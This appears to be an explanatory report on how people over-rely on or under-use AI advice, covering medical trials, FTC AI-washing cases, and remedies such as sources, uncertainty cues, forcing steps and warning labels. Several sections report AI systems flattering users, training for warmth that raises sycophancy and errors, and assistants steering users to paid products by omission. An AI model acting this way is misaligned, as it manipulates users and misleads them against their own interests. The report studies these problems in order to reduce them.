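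A good record can mislead people when the task changes. Dratsch and colleagues built up their imaginary product's credibility with ten correct suggestions before introducing any errors. Users of a real assistant might see it write excellent letters for months and then ask it about tax, though its skill with letters is little evidence that it can answer tax questions. People also tend to expect a tool that manages hard tasks to manage easy ones. Earlier studies cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that mistakes on easy tasks lowered people's opinion of a system more than mistakes on hard ones. But AI systems that manage hard tasks don't reliably manage easy ones. Liu and colleagues mention models that answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, and few people would expect that mistake from software that can summarise a scientific article.

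Finally, people who let a system do their work may lose the skill they need to check it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 endoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at finding problems without it. If very experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better because of their skill, losing that skill would make later errors harder to catch. Shaw and Nave also found, as did Jones and colleagues, that people who enjoy demanding thinking were harder to mislead. Knowledge of the subject didn't help in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but participants rated their own knowledge, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".

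### Rejecting good advice

Many people also reject AI advice that would have helped them. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists who were wrong at first adopted the AI's correct answer only 64% of the time. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times, but abandoned a right answer after wrong advice only 17 times. Accepting all the good advice would have helped them more than resisting all the bad advice, if both kinds of error do similar harm.

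Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI is better, a person who accepted all its answers would match it, so a team that does worse must be rejecting some good advice. If the person is better, the team is probably following some bad advice. The average doesn't show how often each happened.

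Doctors in several trials also failed to get the full benefit of a capable system. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI still didn't reliably outperform the AI alone.

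Some of the lost benefit may come from people failing to get a correct answer from the AI rather than rejecting one, which is not under-reliance in the strict sense. A doctor might miss out on a correct diagnosis, for example, by leaving out a symptom or asking the wrong question. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used AI models to identify medical conditions. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual resources.

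### Do more accurate models help?

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right, and its user catches half of the 200 errors. A better model gets 99% right on the same questions, but the user now rarely checks and catches only one of the ten errors. Over-reliance, measured as the share of errors the user accepts, has risen from 50% to 90%, while the number of errors accepted has fallen from 100 to nine.

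A user who already misses half of a model's errors can at worst miss all of them. If a new model makes less than half as many errors, that user will be misled less often, even if they miss every error. A smaller improvement might not be enough. If the model's error rate fell by a fifth and the user's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, more errors would get through than before.

The calculation assumes that people keep asking the same number of questions about the same things, but they may not. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency will make 50% more harmful approvals. People may also give a more accurate model more serious work, and nine errors in contracts or prescriptions could do more damage than 100 in party invitations.

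Some evidence suggests that people become less watchful after an AI succeeds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They caught more of these defects right after the agent had visibly failed, but this effect shrank if the agent had done a task correctly in between. People supervising an agent that rarely fails would have few visible failures to remind them to check its work carefully.

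Each error also takes longer to find as AI becomes more accurate. At five minutes a check, a user would spend 25 minutes per error found with the 80% accurate assistant and more than eight hours with the 99% accurate one. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. Many users could reasonably stop checking ordinary answers at that point, but the few remaining errors may concern something important, and users have no quick way to tell which answers are wrong.

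*The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that an AI's accuracy also affects its users' skill. In the model, people gain skill by working on cases the AI would have failed, and lose skill by delegating cases to it. To keep their skill constant, the share of cases they must do themselves is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much skill they gain from working on a case it would have failed, and γ is how much they lose from delegating a case. If φ is ten times γ, they must do about 33% of cases themselves when the AI fails 20% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time.

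The exact shares depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. That assumption seems too strict, since a radiologist can also learn from a scan that the AI read correctly. The paper's estimate for radiology is 92%, but it falls to 67% when the model allows for some learning from verification. A hospital that followed even the lower figure would give up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

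## How is users' trust exploited?

Exploitation occurs when someone gains from users' unearned trust in an AI system. The gain needn't be planned. For example, a company might discover that its chatbot's flattery brings users back, and leave it in place. A hospital that stops checking an AI system's work may also harm patients, but this isn't exploitation if nobody profits from the mistake.

Sellers exploit trust when they make false or empty claims about a product. Designers can make a system seem more reliable than it is, and outsiders such as advertisers and fraudsters can take advantage of an assistant that people already trust.

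### False claims about AI products

"AI washing" means exaggerating or inventing what a product's AI can do. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, began more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026).

Workado sold a program for detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it just 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC also alleged that the developers had prepared the model to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had used blog posts and Wikipedia entries too. Workado paid no fine, according to the law firm Benesch. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim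 about its detectors, tell customers about the order, and file compliance reports for four years.

Cox Media Group told small businesses that its "Active Listening" service used AI to pick up conversations through smart devices and target adverts at the speakers. The FTC alleged in 2026 that the service used no voice data at all. Customers were instead getting email lists from data brokers, at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two marketing firms that worked with it agreed to pay $25,000 each. The settlement became final in August (The Desk, 2026).

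Air AI marketed AI agents to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had made millions of dollars by misleading customers about business growth, earnings and refunds, according to CFO Dive. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the case also concerned claims about replacing human employees. The 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators couldn't pay most of it, so the operators will pay $50,000.

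In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised clinical notes at four large hospital systems. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was misleading. The settlement included no monetary penalty, according to the website State of AI. A hospital could hardly have checked the figure itself, because experts would have to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

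All four cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations. The payments may be too small to deter false claims, as the $50,000 payment in the Air AI case is a small fraction of the millions the company allegedly took in. But Benesch reports judgments of more than $20 million against the founders of another company, Click Profit. A company that breaks a final FTC order can also face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, so the orders probably deter repeat false claims better than initial ones.

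A claim can be deceptive even if nobody has shown that it is false. Otherwise a company could protect itself by never testing its product. DLA Piper (2026) points out that several recent FTC cases concerned claims that lacked enough evidence. Regulators are still working out what evidence an AI accuracy claim needs. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects them to ask how the developer trained and tested the model.

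Fleischaker also reports that the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, has criticised companies for advertising unreleased AI features and for demonstrations that suggested better performance than the product could consistently deliver. Other companies had based productivity claims on users' impressions, which may simply reflect misplaced trust.

The FTC can pursue suppliers as well as sellers. It charged Cox's two partners with providing the sales material that misled small businesses. In December 2025, however, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce made-up customer reviews. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, the FTC had decided that its original complaint didn't meet the legal standard.

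### Empty and forged seals

A seller can mislead people with a genuine certificate. Suppose the developer of the fracture-detection software holds a certificate for how it manages AI, and puts the certification logo and the words "certified AI you can trust" beside a picture of the software. A hospital would naturally conclude that someone had tested the software. Under US law, advertising can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer, even when each statement is literally true.

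Some seals are backed by little or no checking. A marketing department can design an "AI Safety Verified" logo without any checks, and a certifier can collect fees without doing the checks it promises. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, the web-seal company, had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified sites while telling the public that it reviewed every site each year. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. That case concerned websites, and none of the four AI cases above involved a seal.

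Forgers can copy a real certifier's logo. A buyer can detect this by checking the certificate with the certifier, but a forger could also invent a certifier with its own website and register. The buyer would then have to find out who, if anyone, had accredited it.

Forgery also makes genuine seals less informative. In the earlier example, 270 trustworthy systems and 70 untrustworthy ones held a seal. If the makers of another 200 untrustworthy systems copied the logo, and buyers didn't check, the chance that a system with the seal was trustworthy would fall from 79% to 50%. The seal would then be worth much less to the honest companies that had paid for it.

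### Flattery

An AI system can also win unearned trust through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts chosen from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had decided that each of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

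The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. They instructed it to treat the person's behaviour as justified in one group and unjustified in the other. After eight rounds, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot's ability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

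There was no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people giving lower ratings to a chatbot that criticised them. Some participants may also have been right about their own quarrels. Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues largely avoids the second problem, because participants imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The approving reply still raised trust by about 6% and made people 62% more convinced they were right. Flattery therefore seems to raise trust even when the advice is bad and the trust is unwarranted.

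Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They seem to have thought its opinion was neutral, whereas people who ask a friend for support know roughly how to allow for the friend's bias.

### Warmth and certainty

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies and found that a friendly, human-like tone made no detectable difference to how people judged a dispute. But training a model to sound warm can also change the content of its replies.

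In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made replies from real chatbot conversations warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors, especially when users sounded sad or stated a false belief.

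| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a sign of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a sign of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. All the warm models except one small one did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer comparing those scores would probably miss the problem. But the five models date from 2024, and companies may train for warmth more carefully. The results show that warmth can reduce accuracy, but they don't measure how much accuracy any current product has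 lost.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how a chatbot's warmth affects users when the facts in its answers stay the same. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. One group used a neutral chatbot, while the other used one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

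When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with it if it was warm. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreeing, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though that result could more easily be due to chance. So warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often participants got the answer right.

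Warmth didn't stop people from checking, either. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences people later, when they have to choose between conflicting sources. That fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the study may understate the effect of a truly impersonal style.

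Systems can win trust just as easily by displaying certainty. If a system labels 200 answers "90% sure" and gets only 140 right, users will face 60 errors when they expected 20. A system's manner can have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse.

### Exploitation without a plan

Developers can unintentionally build a flattering or overconfident system. They often have people compare two replies, then train the model to be more likely to produce the kind those people prefer.

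Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies, each with one that is correct but unwelcome and one that is pleasant but wrong. In ten pairs, they spot the error and choose the correct reply. In the other 90, they can't tell which is right, and choose the pleasant reply 60% of the time. The pleasant reply then wins 54 of the 100 comparisons, so training favours it, although every rater wanted the truth. If raters could spot the error in 30 pairs, the pleasant reply would win only 42.

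Competition can add to the problem. A company that tests two versions of its assistant may keep the one that more users return to, and the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest this could be the more flattering one. A company that chose the less flattering version might lose customers to a rival. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 partly supports this. It withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update flattered users excessively. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. But complaints after the release also gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw it. Users can punish obvious flattery, but they are less likely to notice when it is subtler.

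The lack of a plan matters when judging the people involved, but a company knowingly exploits its users if it learns what is happening and keeps the feature because it is profitable.

### Borrowing a trusted assistant

Trust in an assistant is also valuable to other companies. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask an assistant about travel insurance, and half buy the policy it recommends. An insurer pays for the assistant to recommend a policy that costs $15 more for the same cover. Together the buyers lose $75,000 a month, but each loses too little to notice. The assistant can do this without saying anything false, by leaving out the cheaper policy.

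A "sponsored" label works fairly well for an advert that appears separately from the answer. It helps less when payment changes the advice itself, because the user can't see what the assistant would otherwise have recommended. An assistant's reputation for neutrality makes such steering more valuable. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The experiment didn't test advertising, but the same belief might well make paid advice more persuasive.

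A deployer can also benefit from a well-known model's reputation while changing how its own chatbot behaves. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint of the warmth study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report that instructing a model to be warm could reduce its accuracy even without retraining, though less consistently. They warn that bad actors could use such systems to exploit vulnerable people.

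Fraudsters can exploit trust in a known assistant without using the real model, by imitating its name and appearance. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about how they judge websites, in which design was the cue mentioned most often. People also relied on names they recognised. The better the real assistant's record, the more readily people will give an imitation their money or private information.

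### Where service ends

Developers have good reasons to make assistants warm and confident. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges that they often add warmth to comfort users. A friendly tone may also help someone ask an embarrassing medical question, or help students who find human experts hard to approach. Confidence can be useful too. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected a lot of correct advice, and they might have rejected more if every answer had been hedged.

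There is also a case for letting users choose. If adults prefer a cheerful assistant, a company that gives them one is arguably providing a service, much like a doctor with a good bedside manner. But users may not know how much accuracy they give up for that cheerfulness. People disagree about how much a company has to tell users before their choice makes the practice acceptable.

One useful test is whether a feature would still win people's trust if they knew how the company had chosen it. Workado's "98 percent" claim would fail, because nobody who knew about the 53% would rely on it. A link to a relevant source would pass. A paid recommendation would also pass if the user would still accept it after learning about the payment, but many would fail.

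Whether a chatbot's warmth exploits users' trust can depend on why the company chose it and how it affects accuracy. Suppose a health service gives its chatbot a friendly tone because patients then describe their symptoms more fully, and the service checks that the answers stay accurate. Patients who learned this would have no reason to trust the chatbot less. If a company kept the same tone because it increased return visits, even though its own tests found more medical errors, most patients would probably feel misled. An outsider can't distinguish these cases by reading the conversation alone, so an auditor would need to see which versions the company compared and what it measured.

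The test is whether a company won trust fairly, and giving users the information may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a banner warning people about a chatbot's flattery made them trust it slightly less, but left them about as convinced that they were in the right as they were without it.

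## What reduces over-reliance?

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance with explanations, expressions of doubt, warnings and enforced pauses. Users who become suspicious of AI in general also reject right answers, so a remedy should be judged by whether people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations often make all of an AI's answers more convincing, even though a bad answer ought to come with bad reasons. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants who saw written reasons for the AI's assessment followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who saw no reasons. They followed wrong advice 62.3% of the time, compared with 60.0%, a difference that could be chance. Their decisions were slightly more accurate overall, but the AI was right three times out of four, so anything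 that made people agree with it more often would have had that effect.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations against links to sources. Its 308 participants answered factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each one was correct.

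| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points without reducing agreement with right ones. That is the effect a remedy should have, but it was modest. People with links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and they opened a source for only about 28% of the answers that had one.

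Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is about half, not two-thirds. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, presumably because they could catch the error with simple arithmetic.

That fits the theory from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested a similar idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. According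 to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze alone.

An explanation helps people check an AI's answer when checking it is easier than solving the problem themselves. For example, tracing a proposed route through a maze is easier than finding one. But if an AI tells a patient that a mole looks cancerous because its border is irregular, judging the border takes much the same skill as making the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think that most tasks are more like diagnosing the mole than solving the maze, which would explain why explanations have so often disappointed.

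### Expressed uncertainty

A system's wording strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

Whether such wording helps depends on which answers the assistant marks as doubtful. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 30 as doubtful, and its user ignores those 30. If they include 15 of the 20 wrong answers, the user avoids 15 errors and loses 15 right answers. If the assistant marks 30 at random, the user avoids about six errors and loses about 24 right answers.

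The experiments disagree, perhaps partly for this reason. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and found that the system's first-person expressions of doubt made them agree with it less and answer more accurately. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared interfaces and also found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow right advice and resist wrong advice. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

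In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people judged eight AI answers to medical questions, half of them wrong. Some saw a single uncertainty score for the answer, others a score for each part of the reasoning, and others coloured highlights on doubtful words. None of these displays made people more accurate. With the single score, agreement with right answers fell from 82.7% to 76.6% and agreement with wrong ones rose from 51.7% to 55.1%, though neither change was clearly more than chance. With scores for each part of the reasoning, people opened links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. One person explained that the tool had already summarised the key information, so the scores may have replaced the checking they were meant to prompt.

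*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested highlighting alongside two other remedies. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, then saw advice from an AI model and could change their answers. The table covers cases where the advice differed from their first answer.

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
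|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% |
| Reminder to verify added | 71% | 44% |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 points, but it also reduced how much of the good advice people took by 14 points. The drop in good advice taken could be due to chance, but it is still a concern. Participants also tended to gain more confidence from poor decisions about the advice than from good ones.

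### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. If the assistant in the earlier example withheld its 30 doubtful answers, the user would see 70, five of them wrong. The error rate would fall from 20% to about 7% without any effort from the user. But the user would also miss 15 right answers, and a user who gets no answer may ask a chatbot that abstains less often.

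When an AI sometimes withholds advice, how people treat the advice it does give matters too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. One group got AI advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice when it judged that its advice would help, and got none on two decisions. Both groups then got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

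Among people who rated their financial expertise highly, 53.3% of those with the selective adviser accepted its final advice, compared with 38.2% of those with the constant one. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with the selective adviser and 73.4% with the constant one, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When their own first answer was poor, their acceptance of the constant adviser's suggestions fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later, while their acceptance of the selective adviser's suggestions held up. They also found the selective adviser less mentally demanding.

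All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the higher acceptance among self-rated experts means less under-reliance. People who become more receptive might also accept more wrong advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would. The researchers also chose at random which decisions got no advice. A real system would try to stay silent where it was likely to be wrong, and most of the reduction in over-reliance would come from doing that well.

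### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that medicine and aviation used such steps, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before chatbots. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

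When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% if they faced one of the extra steps. With an extra step, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, which was still below the 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

Across all the questions, the extra steps made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy where the AI was right was about 67% with the extra steps and 72% without. People apparently gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about five where it was right. If those effects held for other systems, and both kinds of mistake did equal harm, the extra steps would improve results only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth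 of the time. The five-point loss is a rough inference, but it suggests that forcing every user of a very accurate system to stop and think could do more harm than good. Requiring the extra steps makes more sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than missing a right one.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. For the logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, having people work out the AI's answer from its reasoning reduced over-reliance. When the same experiment asked people to guess how many beans were in a jar, those who had to finish the AI's calculation themselves moved towards its advice less often, evidently because many didn't think the calculation was worth doing. They moved towards helpful advice 67%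 of the time, down from 91%, and towards unhelpful advice 57%, down from 85%.

People also tend to dislike forcing steps. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the system as more complex when it included them, and the 2026 comparison of forcing steps notes that the most effective ones often frustrate users. A company that wants its customers to come back therefore has little reason to add them.

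### Feedback

In a study by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped participants resist an adviser that was always wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than the AI's stated confidence does, even when that confidence is accurate. But feedback can fail in three ways, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026): people may not change their stated beliefs about the AI, they may change them too little, or they may change them but rely on the AI as much as before. The paper suggests trying other formats, such as a running summary of the AI's performance.

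A separate accuracy score for each kind of task would probably be more useful than one overall score. If an AI legal assistant gets 99% of dates right but only 85% of case citations, its user can accept the dates and look up the cases. An overall average wouldn't show the user which answers need more checking. But someone has to check which answers were right to produce these scores, and a person using a chatbot at home rarely can.

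### Warning people about flattery

Warnings are easy to add, and lawmakers are considering them for chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warning labels protect people from a flattering AI. They recruited 2,800 people who had been in a certain kind of quarrel, such as one about excluding someone, and analysed the results of 2,610. Each participant discussed their own quarrel with a chatbot that was instructed to flatter them, using instructions like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

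The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and judged how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise make amends.

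The plain statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings, compared with no banner, as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Rating | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
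| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | no detectable change | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Having been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

All of these effects are small. With a d of −0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Apart from the one blank result, the changes in the first five rows are unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in the last two rows, which concern the chatbot's influence on people's view of their quarrel, could be due to chance.

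Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot but not how much it sways them. The evidence that warnings don't reduce its sway is stronger for willingness to make amends than for feeling in the right. The effect on feeling in the right (−0.09) is close to the effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), though only the second was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The plausible range for the stronger warning's effect on feeling in the right extends to −0.20, so a small but useful reduction is still possible. For willingness to make amends, the same warning's plausible range stops at +0.09, so a useful effect is unlikely.

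The experiment also can't show what would happen if trust fell a lot, because the warnings barely lowered it. But the warnings were blunt and stayed on screen throughout, and a real company would be unlikely to use harsher ones. Trying to protect users by changing their attitude to a chatbot will probably change that attitude only slightly, and the effect on their behaviour is even less certain.

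One likely reason is that the warnings didn't change the flattery. People who saw them felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot as people who didn't. The warnings also gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot but nothing to check, such as the other side of the quarrel.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* shows that a warning can sometimes do better. In one version of the experiment, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On the logic questions, this was the only remedy that clearly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. It had no such benefit when people guessed the number of beans in a jar. The reminder may have worked on the logic questions because they contain everything needed to check the answer, whereas a photograph of a jar doesn't. The experiment didn't test this explanation,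 and people may stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which changing the task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they said they trusted it. A company that tracked only trust could therefore miss that its users were still following the same bad advice. For flattery, changing the model would be more direct. For example, it could ask about the other person's point of view before taking a side, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

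### When is an answer worth checking?

Users can't check every answer, so a simple rule is to check when the chance that an answer is wrong, multiplied by the loss if it is, exceeds the cost of checking. For example, if acting on a wrong answer would lose $400 and checking takes $10 worth of time, checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5% of such answers are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss from not checking is $20, twice the cost of checking.

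Making checking cheaper makes it worthwhile at lower error rates. If a link to the right paragraph cut the cost from $10 to $3, checking would be worthwhile even at a 1% error rate.

The rule assumes that the user knows the error rate for this kind of question, but a rough estimate can be enough. A user who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% should act as if it were 3%, which gives an expected loss of $12, enough to justify checking.

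It also assumes that checking finds the error. If the error rate is 5% and the user would spot only 40% of errors, a check costs $10 but saves only $8 on average. A poor check can also do harm if it leads the user to reject a right answer or feel certain of a wrong one.

The person who checks may not be the one who bears the loss. Suppose a clerk's mistake costs a pensioner $400 but costs the clerk only the equivalent of $50 in trouble at work. At a 5% error rate, the pensioner's expected loss is $20, so a $10 check is worth making. But the clerk's expected loss is only $2.50, so the clerk has no selfish reason to make it. Money affected over-reliance in the maze studies, so an employer who pays staff only for speed should expect them to check less.

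### What deployers can do

An organisation that uses AI at scale can find out things that a single user can't, such as the AI's error rate. A pensions office that has AI draft 2,000 letters a month could ask an expert to check 200 of them, chosen at random because complaints reveal only the errors that someone noticed. If six were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate would be 3%, though anything from about 1% to 6% would be plausible.

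A breakdown of the errors by subject could be more useful than the total. Suppose all six errors were among the 50 letters about early retirement. The error rate for that subject would be around 12%, while the rate for the rest would probably be below 2%. With the costs in the earlier example, staff should check every letter about early retirement, and the office could keep sampling the others. It would need to repeat the exercise regularly, especially after changing models.

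The office can measure how well its staff check letters by planting errors, much as Liu and colleagues planted falsehoods in their chatbot's answers. If staff catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%. If they also caught 12 real errors that month, there were probably about 30 real errors, and about 18 went out in the post. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Before the letters go out, somebody also has to remove any planted errors that staff missed. It seems fair to tell staff that the office plants errors, without saying which letters contain them.

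Managers should also count how many sound letters staff send back, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Liu and colleagues suggest watching for habits such as pasting whole paragraphs unread, and stepping in only when they appear. That would spare careful users constant interruptions, but pasting a good paragraph is not a mistake, and many employees would reasonably resent software that records their every click.

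Finally, staff need to do some of the work without AI to keep the skill they need to check its output. They might write one letter in ten themselves, including some difficult ones. The office would also learn how many errors people make unaided, which it needs to know to judge whether the AI is helping. When mistakes would be too serious to go without the AI's help, as with hospital scans, a doctor can record a judgement before looking at the AI's.

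## Can an AI system itself be trustworthy or responsible?

Know Center named its seal "Trustworthy AI", though people normally use the word "trustworthy" about each other. If trustworthiness is only how reliably a system does what its users depend on it to do, software can have it. But people who call a colleague trustworthy often also mean that the colleague wishes them well and will answer for mistakes. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be trustworthy in this sense. The answer affects which claims and whose name should appear on a marker.

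### Reliance without trust

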